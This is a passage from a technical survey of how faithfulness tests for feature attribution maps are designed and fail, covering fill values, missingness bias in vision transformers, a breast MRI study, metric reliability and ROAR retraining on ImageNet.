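This difference is called the symmetric relevance gain. With it, the 40 versions of the test produced seven different rankings, which disagreed only on the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom. The scores also varied less across the 40 versions. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the best of the six methods in the final comparison, the standard deviation was about 0.02, compared with 0.10 for deletion and 0.11 for insertion.

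Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne use nearly the same calculation in *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) for a different purpose, to estimate how good a map is compared with all possible maps. They subtract the score of the same map with its ranking reversed. On two small datasets they could check this against every possible ranking, 3,628,800 of them for the dataset with 10 features. In that check, one comparison with the reversed ranking preserved the original order of explanations about as well as averaging over more than six random rankings. The reversed ranking is therefore a control that takes little computation, but it doesn't test whether the original score was right.

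Picard and colleagues tested the combined score with 10 fill values and 12 attribution methods, and found it as unstable as deletion and insertion. They attribute its earlier success to a lack of fill values that remove a lot of information. The larger number of methods may also have contributed to the different result, since it creates more chances for methods with similar scores to switch ranks.

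The two-input model supports the sceptical view. In the last column of the table, the combined score is higher for x₂ with one fill value (2.0 against 0.6) and higher for x₁ with the other (3.6 against 0.5). Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score cancels the effect of a fill value that is generally harsh or gentle, which seems to be a large part of the problem in practice. It can't cancel the effect of changing what the input is compared with. The combined score improves on deletion alone and needs only one more pass through the pixels, but researchers who use it should still report results for several different kinds of fill value.

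### Responses that depend on accidents of training

Hooker and colleagues objected that a fall in confidence might come from distribution shift instead of lost information. Hase, Xie and Bansal questioned this reasoning in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). They argue that replacing the features undoubtedly caused the change in a particular trained network's prediction, and that a network familiar with the altered input would be a different network.

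Hase and colleagues see a different problem. People expect an explanation to reflect what the network has learned from its data about which features count as evidence. But on inputs unlike anything in the data, the network's response depends heavily on things the data didn't determine, such as the random starting weights and the developer's choice of settings. Hase and colleagues call an explanation or test based on such responses "socially misaligned", a term they borrow from Jacovi and Goldberg, because it tells people something other than what they expect.

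One example is a language model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the researcher replaces it with a placeholder that never appeared in the training data. Every altered input is then the same lone placeholder, and training did not determine the model's output for it. Suppose the model gives "awful" a 95% probability of being negative. The word seems to matter a lot if the model's starting weights happen to give the placeholder a 50% probability of being negative, but hardly at all if they happen to give it 90%, even though both versions of the model may have learned exactly the same thing about "awful".

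Blücher and colleagues found evidence that training has a similar effect on photographs. They compared two ResNet50 networks trained with different procedures. Flat patches of the average colour quickly destroyed the standard network's confidence, while the other network, whose training included heavily altered photographs, kept predicting the correct class even when much of the picture was hidden. A researcher could not have guessed this difference from the pictures alone. The comparison doesn't show how much the random starting weights matter, because the training procedures differed by design.

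Hase and colleagues propose training the network on altered inputs before anyone tests an explanation. They add a second copy of each training text, with most of its words hidden at random and the label unchanged. The network learns to handle hidden words, and unlike in a retraining test, the developer then uses and explains that same network.

They tried this training on language models. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets, and accuracy on texts with hidden words rose by up to 22.9 points. In networks with ordinary training, accuracy depended heavily on how the words were hidden. Replacing them with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than using the placeholder did, while attention masking, which makes the network skip the hidden words, worked about as well as the placeholder. These differences almost disappeared after the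 new training.

The training also changed the scores of explanations. On a dataset of sentence pairs, hiding the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the confidence of ordinary networks by 82 points, compared with 34 for Integrated Gradients. In networks that had learned to handle hidden words, the drops were 75 points for LIME and 43 for Integrated Gradients, so LIME still scored higher but its lead shrank by a third. Hase and colleagues argue that high scores are easier to get when altered inputs are unfamiliar, because a network's confidence is then more easily pushed to an extreme.

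The method has to be part of training, so researchers can't use it to test explanations of a network that is already trained. Hiding words at random also doesn't prepare a network for every pattern an attribution method might produce. Hase and colleagues don't claim that the method completely removes the influence of the starting weights. They tested it only on text, where hiding a word is simpler than hiding part of a photograph.

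## Hiding parts of breast MRI scans

Some image networks can leave out a hidden part of the picture, so the researcher doesn't need a fill value. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen compared this option with three ordinary fill values in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, their study of breast MRI.

The researchers used 1,022 scans from a public dataset. Each scan shows one breast and has one of three labels: no lesion, benign or malignant. They trained a network on 792 scans, used 114 for validation and kept 116 for testing. The network is a vision transformer that processes a scan slice by slice, combines the slices and gives each label a probability.

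The researchers applied seven attribution methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use only the network's attention weights, while Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine those weights with gradients. They also used Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients. They then ran deletion and insertion tests in steps of 5% of the patches.

### Leaving a patch out

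A vision transformer first cuts an image into patches, often 14 × 14 of them, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token collects information from all the tokens as a weighted average. The weights come from a formula called softmax:

weight of token j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k)

where s_j is a score that the network computes for token j, and the sum runs over all tokens. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, hide a patch by replacing its score with a large negative number. Its weight is then practically zero, and the remaining weights still add up to 1. For example, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first one is hidden, the other two get 0.73 and 0.27.

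This is called attention masking. It doesn't work in a convolutional network, which slides its filters over an unbroken grid of pixels and needs some value at every position.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs instead. They found that a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. The network seemed to be responding to the pattern of black squares, which Jain and colleagues call missingness bias. A small transformer that skipped the same patches either kept its answer of "flatworm" or changed it to the related "sea slug".

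The bias can make an occlusion test useless. Jain and colleagues tested four explanations on each network: the network's own LIME explanation, one from a network of the same design trained with a different random seed, one from the other design, and a random one. On the ResNet-50, hiding the top patches changed the predictions about equally fast for all four. On the transformer, its own explanation did best and the random one changed few predictions. Skipping patches explained only part of this difference, because black patches also disturbed the transformer much less than they disturbed the ResNet.

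Jain and colleagues concluded that researchers can test transformers by dropping patches, without retraining them. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) likewise describes this method as free of missingness bias. This is probably too optimistic. Covert and colleagues found that predictions stayed close to those for the full image when less than a quarter of the patches were missing. When more were missing, the predictions diverged unless the researchers had first fine-tuned the network on images with missing patches. A network trained only on whole images hasn't learned to make predictions from partial ones, even when the missing patches are dropped rather than covered.

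In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a transformer that correctly detected a tumour on a brain scan but classified the scan as healthy when black patches covered other parts and left the tumour visible. They measure this bias by how much the proportion of predictions in each class changes when they remove random patches. By this measure, attention masking helped only slightly on at least one of their three medical image sets. A linear correction of the network's outputs, which takes seconds to fit, often worked much better.

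Their measure may overstate bias on medical scans. If the random patches hide the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer for what is left, so some of the shift may not be bias. The correction also changes the model, so the explanations describe the corrected model rather than the original.

### Scores with four ways of hiding

Poolpol and colleagues used the five gradient-based methods to compare the ways of hiding a patch. The table shows the deletion scores, where lower is better.

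| Method | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The last GMAR entry is uncertain, because the study also gives it as 0.445.

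With black fill, random removal scored 0.355 (95% confidence interval 0.348 to 0.363) and the best method scored 0.346 (0.340 to 0.353). The intervals overlap, so a researcher who saw only these results might conclude that no method did better than random removal. With attention masking, random removal scored 0.512 and the best methods scored 0.336, a gap about 20 times as large for the same network and maps.

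The likely reason is that this black fill destroys the network's confidence whichever part of the breast it covers. A network whose output no longer depended on the scan would score about 1/3, because its three probabilities add up to 1 and the study averages over the three classes. With black fill, even random removal brought the score within 0.022 of that level, so good maps could do almost no better. With attention masking, the network stayed confident for much longer as parts were removed at random.

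However, the black and white fill values in this study were extreme. The researchers rescaled the scans to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then set black to −10 and white to 10, both outside the range of the test scans. When they used the darkest value in each scan instead, Grad-CAM beat random removal by 0.153, not much less than the 0.176 with attention masking. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against using extreme fill values, but weaker evidence that attention masking is necessary.

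The published intervals are probably too wide. The study calculates the interval for the overall score by averaging the limits of the three classes' intervals. This ignores that random errors in separate groups of scans partly cancel out. If the three intervals are about equally wide, the correct one would be narrower by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. All the methods also ran on the same 116 scans, so comparing them scan by scan would be more precise. The advantage over random removal with black fill may therefore be real, but it's too small to be of much use.

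### Which method comes first

Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM were the two best methods in every column, but their order changed. Gradient Attention Rollout led by 0.001 when black covered the hidden parts. Grad-CAM led with white and with the darkest value, and the two tied with attention masking. On only the first 30% of the deletion steps, Gradient Attention Rollout led 0.110 to 0.117. In the insertion test, Grad-CAM led 0.637 to 0.621.

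The way patches are hidden seems to have a weaker effect on the ranking than the strong one Poolpol and colleagues report. In their deletion scores, the same three methods trailed in every column, HiResCAM was always last, and only methods with similar scores swapped places. The differences between the top two were all small enough to be noise. Changing from deletion to insertion mattered more for HiResCAM, which came third in the insertion test.

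If the findings of Covert and colleagues apply to this network, the first 30% of the deletion test is probably the most reliable part. After that, so much of each scan is missing that the network's output may change for reasons other than the importance of the hidden parts.

Other studies don't settle which of the two methods is better. Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared them on images of blood cells and breast ultrasound scans, using four transformers. They report that Grad-CAM consistently did better, but in their published scores it did better in only four of eight deletion comparisons and six of eight insertion comparisons. Covert and colleagues found that Grad-CAM did no better than random on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, but clearly better than random on bone X-rays.

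### Maps for one class and maps for all classes

Part of a method's score depends on whether its map is class-specific. A class-specific map shows what raised the score of one particular class, such as "malignant". Grad-CAM produces such maps because it starts from the gradient of that class's score. A class-agnostic map is the same whichever class the researcher asks about. Attention rollout, for example, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers:

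rollout = A(1) × A(2) × … × A(B)

where A(1) to A(B) are the tables of weights in the network's B layers. No class appears in this formula.

The deletion test tracks the network's confidence in one class, which puts class-agnostic maps at a disadvantage. If a scan contains one area that suggests cancer and another that suggests a benign lump, a class-agnostic map may mark both. Hiding the benign-looking area could then raise the network's confidence in cancer, and the map would get a worse score even if it correctly showed everything the network had used.

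To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the class-specific maps over the three classes, making them class-agnostic. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the score for random removal (0.512). Gradient Attention Rollout worsened from 0.336 to 0.409, about level with last-layer attention (0.407) and attention rollout (0.413). Much of the two methods' advantage therefore seems to come from being computed for a specific class.

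The conversion may exaggerate this effect. For the averaged maps, the researchers also counted negative gradients as positive, so the maps changed in two ways at once. They don't claim that averaging is the best way to remove class information.

### A weak network and a single task

The network was right on only 57% of the test scans. It did best on malignant cases, but missed almost half of them. Poolpol and colleagues reply that an explanation should be faithful to the model whether or not the model is any good. That is correct by definition, but the ranking could be different for a better network, which might rely on other features or be more confident.

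Scans without a lesion, which make up a third of the averaged score, are a further problem. The network may classify a scan as clear because it detected nothing suspicious anywhere. The evidence is then the absence of suspicious areas across the whole scan, not the content of a few patches, so hiding patches can't remove it. The maps of a scan without a lesion varied a lot between methods, and it's not obvious what a faithful map should look like.

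The study covers one task and one network design. It shows that an extreme fill value can hide real differences between methods, but it can't show how often this happens.

### Measuring the reliability of the tests

When two tests rank methods differently, the simplest explanation is that the tests are noisy. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined this with methods that psychologists use to check questionnaires and exams. A reliable test gives consistent results, and a valid one measures what it is meant to. Reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. They checked only reliability because nobody knows the correct saliency maps.

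They used a small convolutional network and 10,000 tiny photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. They scored four attribution methods and an edge detector, which does not use the network. They then ranked the methods on each photograph and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the rankings agreed. The highest alpha was 0.48, below the usual minimum of 0.65. Without the edge detector, which was easy to rank, the highest was 0.37.

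These low alpha values mean that the best method on average may not be the best for the next photograph, which matters to a doctor looking at a single scan. The average scores were still precise, with very narrow confidence intervals, because they were based on 10,000 photographs.

Tomsett and colleagues also found that which methods did best depended on the order in which they hid the pixels, a difference that noise can't easily explain. When they hid the most important pixels first, SHAP and a method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel value did best. When they hid the least important pixels first, the edge detector and another method with edge-like maps did best. The fill value was probably one cause. Maps that mark edges give low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting such an area with the average colour removes little information. Tomsett and colleagues warn that results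 from one network and one task may not apply elsewhere.

### Disagreement without noise

Shanklin and colleagues argue that even perfectly precise tests would disagree, because faithfulness is "incompletely specified". An explanation is faithful if it describes the model correctly, but a heat map can be read in several ways. It might mean that the highlighted area is necessary for the prediction, that the area is enough for the prediction, or that each number is an estimate of how much the score will change. Each reading leads to a different measure of faithfulness.

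Let s(x) be the model's score for the input x, let φ be the list of attributions, and let R be the set of features that the explanation selects as important. Three common measures are then:

infidelity = average of ( φ · I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )²

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

In the first formula, I is a change to the input, and φ · I is the change in score that the attributions predict for it. Infidelity is low when these predictions are accurate. Sufficiency is low when the selected features are enough to keep the score high. Comprehensiveness is high when removing those features lowers the score substantially. Deletion tests resemble comprehensiveness averaged over selections of different sizes, and insertion tests are similarly related to sufficiency.

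Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four features and a score of 20. Hiding one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations, each of which selects its two highest-ranked features.

| Attributions | Selected features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
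| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The second explanation ranks above the third on sufficiency, because features 2 and 3 alone give a score of 7 while features 3 and 4 alone give 6. The third ranks above the second on comprehensiveness, because removing features 3 and 4 leaves a score of only 1, while removing features 2 and 3 leaves 5. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of hiding each single feature, but it ranks last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness because features 1 and 2 add little to the score without the rest.

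These numbers are exact, so more data or a better fill value wouldn't remove the disagreement. But Shanklin and colleagues chose the scores to produce a reversal, so the example can't be used to estimate how common reversals are in real networks.

In the breast MRI study, the collapse with black fill looks like a measurement failure. HiResCAM's higher rank in the insertion test could reflect a real difference between what the network needs and what is enough for it. The changes at the top of the ranking are too small to attribute to either cause. Fill values are harder to classify, and Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of fill may sometimes be part of the question and at other times only a way of measuring the answer.

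They propose choosing a measure according to what the explanation is for. Their example is American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley-based method splits the 4 points equally, 2 points each, so a lender giving two reasons would name the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either unnamed factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named one. If the record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

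The same reasoning applies when a hospital suspects that a network is using a shortcut. If an X-ray shows both obvious disease and a telltale marker, a comprehensiveness test could miss the shortcut, while a sufficiency test could show that the network still makes the diagnosis when only the marker is left.

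## Removing pixels and retraining on ImageNet

Hase and colleagues prepare a network for hidden features before explaining it. ROAR, the standard retraining test, instead trains a new network after the explanation. Hooker and colleagues described ROAR in a 2018 workshop paper, *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, and presented an expanded version at NeurIPS in 2019.

### How the test works

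For one attribution method and one dataset, the procedure is:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Compute an attribution map for every training image and every test image.
3. In each image, overwrite the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour (the mean of each colour channel).
4. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
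5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there are five networks, and average their accuracy.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

Hooker and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and three sets of photographs: ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images, and the smaller Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes).

Removing the pixels that a good method ranks highest should lead to low accuracy, because the new network would have needed those pixels. Nobody knows in advance how fast accuracy should fall, so a single figure is hard to interpret. Hooker and colleagues therefore compared each method with two rankings that don't depend on the network, one random and one from an edge detector. A method beats random removal if accuracy is lower after removing its top pixels than after removing the same number at random.

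The new network starts from random weights and trains on the altered images so that it can learn that the average colour carries no information about the class.

### Random removal with and without retraining

The original ImageNet network correctly classified 76.68% of the test images. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, not far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. New networks trained on images with 90% of the pixels replaced reached 63.53%.

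This is less surprising than it sounds, because a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels still has about 5,000 pixels after 90% are removed, and random removal leaves them spread over the whole picture. A photograph of 71 by 71 pixels has about as many, and a person could still recognise most objects in it.

Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 points of accuracy that the original network lost, so most of the fall did not come from a lack of information. A researcher who used the whole fall to measure the importance of the missing pixels would have greatly overestimated it.

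This result does not show that deletion tests rank attribution methods in the wrong order. Distribution shift affects every method's score, and if it affected them all equally, the order would stay the same. Removing 90% of the pixels is also extreme, and much of a deletion score comes from images with far fewer pixels missing. Hooker and colleagues' tests on real attribution maps provide better evidence. When they removed the pixels that three common methods ranked highest, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, so the methods seemed to work. After retraining, removing those pixels reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random.

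A reviewer of the conference paper by Hooker and colleagues asked whether any of the experiments separated the effect of a changed distribution from the effect of lost information. Retraining separates them only partly. The new network is trained and tested on images with the same kind of gaps, but the gaps can still influence the result, for example when their shape reveals the class.

### Artificial data with a known answer

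Hooker and colleagues also tried the test on artificial data for which they knew the right ranking. Each example has 16 features, and only the first four carry information about the label:

x = a × z/10 + d × η + ε/10

Here z is a random number, and the label is whether z is positive. The random number η is noise that all 16 features share, and ε is separate noise for each feature. The lists a and d each hold a fixed weight for every feature, and the weights in a are zero for the last 12 features.

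A linear model was fitted, and features were removed in the correct order, in random order and in reverse order. The reverse order is the worst possible ranking because it removes the 12 uninformative features first. These make up 75% of the features, so a sound test should show no loss of accuracy until they are all gone. This happened with retraining. Without retraining, accuracy began to fall much earlier, which made the worst ranking look partly successful.

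A smaller example shows why. Suppose x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η and x₃ = η. A linear model can compute x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2, which equals z, so it uses x₂ and x₃ to cancel the noise in x₁. If a researcher sets x₂ to its average of zero, the same model computes z + η/2 and makes mistakes. A model retrained without x₂ would make no mistakes, because it would compute x₁ − x₃, which also equals z.

The example supports retraining less clearly than it first seems to, because the retraining test is right about the data but arguably wrong about the model. On its own, x₂ carries no information about the label, and the task can be solved without it. But the original model used x₂, with a weight of −1/2, so a faithful explanation of that model should include it.

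### Which methods beat random removal

The table shows the accuracy of retrained networks on ImageNet, in percent. In the three removal columns, lower is better. In the last column, Hooker and colleagues kept the top-ranked 10% of pixels and removed the rest, so higher is better.

| Ranking | Top 10% removed | Top 50% removed | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 | 63.60 |
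| Edge detector | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (Integrated Gradients) | 70.76 | 58.34 | 29.41 | 67.55 |

The gradient method, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation generally did worse than random removal, and the gap was widest with 90% of the pixels removed. At that level, they also did worse than the edge detector on all three datasets. Hooker and colleagues write that the three methods did worse than random removal at every level, but their own figures show that Guided Backpropagation did slightly better with 10% of the pixels removed, by 0.4 to 1.6 points across the three datasets.

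Averaging many noisy maps, as SmoothGrad does, did not help by itself. SmoothGrad, applied to gradients, took 15 times as much computation as a single gradient map and did worse. On Food 101, where the original network had an accuracy of 84.54%, removing 90% of the pixels at random lowered it to 68.37%, while removing the 90% that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered it only to 83.14%.

Two close relatives of SmoothGrad did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps. Both beat random removal by a wide margin on all three datasets. With 90% of the pixels removed, SmoothGrad-Squared brought accuracy on Food 101 down to 8.34%. It's not surprising that the two give similar results, because for any pixel with noisy gradients g,

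average of g² = variance of g + (average of g)²

If the average gradient is close to zero, the last term disappears and the two methods are the same.

Hooker and colleagues could not explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well. Squaring a single map, without averaging, made the basic methods only slightly better than random, so the gain needs both squaring and averaging. They noticed that these two methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove pixels scattered over the image. A conference reviewer suspected that the test might favour a certain style of map and asked for a comparison with coarse maps such as those of Grad-CAM.

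The last column of the table makes the success harder to interpret. Networks trained on only the top 10% of pixels did no better with SmoothGrad-Squared gradient maps than with random pixels, and clearly worse than with plain gradient maps. On Birdsnap and Food 101, SmoothGrad-Squared did beat random pixels in this version of the test, but still did worse than the plain gradient. These results can be consistent with the earlier success, because the highest-ranked pixels, if packed into one part of a dog, may contain less information than the same number of pixels scattered across the picture. Hooker and colleagues put little weight on the version that keeps only the top-ranked pixels because the methods' scores were closer together.

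### What the test costs

Hooker and colleagues don't say how many networks they trained, but the number follows from their design. They tested 18 attribution methods, counting all the variants, on three datasets, with five levels of removal and five runs each:

18 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 1,350 trainings

The keep version doubles the number of training runs to 2,700. The paper reports 540 altered datasets, which matches 18 methods × three datasets × five levels × two versions. Each run took 32,000 steps on ImageNet and 20,000 on the other two datasets, so the removal version alone took about 32 million steps, compared with 32,000 for the original ImageNet network.

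Making the maps also takes a lot of computation. A deletion test needs maps only for the test images, or a sample of them, but a retraining test also needs them for every training image. Integrated Gradients used 25 gradients per image in this study, and SmoothGrad repeated that 15 times, or 375 gradients per map. At that rate, the 1.33 million images in ImageNet require about 500 million gradients, although the same maps can be reused for all levels and runs.

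Training each network once instead of five times would save four fifths of the trainings but make the results less reliable, because networks trained on identical images reach slightly different accuracy when they start from different random weights. On ImageNet, the largest variation between runs that Hooker and colleagues report is 1.32%, for SmoothGrad-Squared with 70% of the pixels removed. If this is a standard deviation in percentage points, two five-run averages would have to differ by almost 2 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 70% of the pixels removed, SmoothGrad-Squared (29.45%) and VarGrad (30.13%) differ by only 0.7 points, so even five runs can't establish which is better. The 3-point gap between the gradient method and random removal with 90% of the pixels removed is much less likely to be due to chance, because accuracy after random removal varied by only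 about 0.13 points.

The five runs don't cover every source of noise, because Hooker and colleagues computed all the maps for a dataset from a single trained network. A reviewer suggested training two networks with different random seeds and checking whether a method ranks the same pixels highest in both. If it doesn't, the result may depend on which network the researchers explained.

Most researchers who use the test now run it on small images. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, ran their other tests on ImageNet but limited ROAR to the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10 because of the computation required. When they ranked pixels with Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or a version of SHAP, accuracy stayed at its original level until 70% of the pixels were gone. *Spectral Integrated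 Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also used CIFAR-10 for its retraining test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the computation required has kept the test to a small scale, but describes it as one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for distribution shift.

### Testing a different network

Because the retrained network is not the one that the maps explain, a reviewer asked Hooker and colleagues what ROAR actually measures.

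The reviewer's example is a set of handwritten digits with a decoy in the corner of each image that reveals the digit. The decoy is similar to the hospital's metal token on chest X-rays. If the original network uses only the decoy, a faithful map scores badly, and a map that also wrongly highlights the digit scores better.

Hooker and colleagues argue that distribution shift makes retraining unavoidable. That is a good reason to distrust tests without retraining, but it doesn't answer the reviewer's question. The programme committee accepted the paper after a long and controversial discussion, and told Hooker and colleagues that more work was needed.

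The test measures how much a newly trained network can still learn about an image's class from the remaining pixels. This may be useful for finding where the information in a dataset lies, but a hospital needs a different test to find out what the particular network it has bought relies on.

### Redundancy

A faithful map can also fail the test when the same information appears in several places. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that uses only the feature x₁, although x₂ would allow the same accuracy. The correct explanation gives all the credit to x₁. When the researcher removes x₁ and retrains, the new model uses x₂ and is just as accurate, so the test rejects the correct explanation.

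Redundancy can even make a correct ranking look worse than a random one. Suppose there are ten features. Two of them, x₁ and x₂, are identical, and each perfectly predicts which of two classes an example belongs to. The other eight are noise. The model relies on x₁, picks up a little of the noise and ignores x₂, so a faithful ranking puts x₁ first and x₂ last. If the researcher removes the top five features, x₂ remains in every example and a retrained model is 100% accurate. If the researcher removes five random features from each example instead, 22% of the examples lose both x₁ and x₂. The retrained model has to guess on those, so its accuracy is about 89%. The random ranking therefore scores better, because removing its features lowers accuracy more.

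Photographs are highly redundant, as the 63.53% accuracy after random removal shows. Hooker and colleagues fault the basic attribution methods for doing no better than chance at finding the redundant pixels. But an attribution map should mark redundant pixels only if the network uses them.

They accept that redundancy makes the test invalid for some models, such as a decision stump, which bases its prediction on a single feature. For such a model, they write, a random ranking can appear to beat the best possible one, and researchers would have to recompute the attributions after each retraining. They maintain that the test is valid for neural networks, because these allow every feature to contribute to the prediction.

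This reply is too optimistic. A network that can use every feature may still ignore some of them. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, point out that nothing in ordinary training guarantees that a network uses all the relevant features in proportion to their value. ROAR expects that once the important features S are gone, the rest of the features N carry almost no information about the class y:

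I(N without S; y) ≈ 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the network did not use some useful features, removing pixels according to a faithful map leaves those features in the image, so the mutual information stays well above zero and the retrained network scores higher than expected.

Cai and colleagues reproduced the original result on three smaller image sets. The gradient method, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random with 90% of the pixels removed. Hooker and colleagues had used black as the reference image for Integrated Gradients but filled removed pixels with the average colour, which may have put that method at a disadvantage. Cai and colleagues used the same value for both, and Integrated Gradients still did worse than random removal, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.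 They blame leftover information, mainly in pixels with negative attributions, which ROAR removes last. The three methods also ranked differently across tasks, with Integrated Gradients first on one image set and last on another.

Zhou and colleagues avoid redundancy by changing the data before training. They gave photographs of birds random labels, then added an artefact such as a watermark to all the photographs with one of the two labels. The birds no longer predict the label, so a network with high accuracy must be using the artefact. None of the five attribution methods they tested consistently placed nearly all of its attribution on the artefact. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% there when the altered region covered 40% of the image. This approach establishes where the attribution should go without retraining on altered images, but only for networks trained on such artificial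 data.

### Removing features in rounds

The other way to handle redundancy is to recompute the attributions after each retraining. Hooker and colleagues suggested this for decision stumps, and *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) applied it to language models under the name Recursive ROAR. The researcher masks a small share of the words in each text, starting with those ranked most important, then retrains the model and computes new attributions for it. The researcher then masks the words that now rank highest and retrains again, repeating the process until no words are left.

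In the example with ten features, the first round removes x₁. The retrained model has to use x₂, so a faithful method now ranks x₂ first, and the second round removes it. Accuracy then falls to 50% after only two removals, and the faithful method clearly beats random removal. This procedure resembles recursive feature elimination, an older technique that selects useful features by repeatedly training a model and dropping the weakest ones. The conference committee had told Hooker and colleagues to discuss that technique.

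*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* compared four attribution methods on eight datasets, using an older type of language model and a transformer. The most faithful method depended on both the model and the task, so a developer can't choose a method based on which was most faithful on someone else's data.

Recursive removal makes the test slower because each round has to wait for the previous one and needs new maps for the whole dataset. In ordinary ROAR, all the levels use the same maps, so the models can be trained in parallel. With five levels and five runs, the ImageNet study would have needed up to 25 times as many maps for recursive removal. Hooker and colleagues said they did not use it because of the scale of their experiments.

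It also moves further from the original model, because after the first round the attributions describe models that exist only for the test. The result shows how well a method explains models of a certain design on a certain task, and it may not hold for the particular model a company has deployed.

### Avoiding the full retraining

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, kept the repeated masking but dropped the retraining. They extended the approach of Hase and colleagues, which trains a model to handle hidden words from the start. They leave half of each training batch intact and, in the other half, hide a random share of each text, from none of it to all of it. They can then mask the top-ranked words, compute new attributions and mask again with the same model.

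Madsen and colleagues tested nine attribution methods on 16 datasets and used a statistical test to check whether the masked texts still resembled the model's training data. They acknowledge that passing this test doesn't prove the resemblance. Methods that work by masking words were generally more faithful than gradient methods. This may be partly because these methods and the faithfulness test both measure what happens when words are masked. Similarly, Shapley values did better in pixel tests that used the same fill value. Like the approach of Hase and colleagues, this one can't test an existing model that was trained in the ordinary way.

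*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) calls retraining image networks "prohibitively expensive". It proposes a different fill value for the removed pixels, which makes retraining unnecessary and saves up to 99% of the computation.

Cai and colleagues stay closer to ROAR, but they keep the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and they fine-tune the explained network instead of training a new one. In their fastest version, they freeze everything except the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into a class. With 10% of the images and 10% of the training rounds, this is 100 times faster than full retraining. Freezing most of the network also partly addresses the objection that retraining tests a different network. A frozen network can't easily learn to use features it didn't use before, so redundancy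 should distort the result less.

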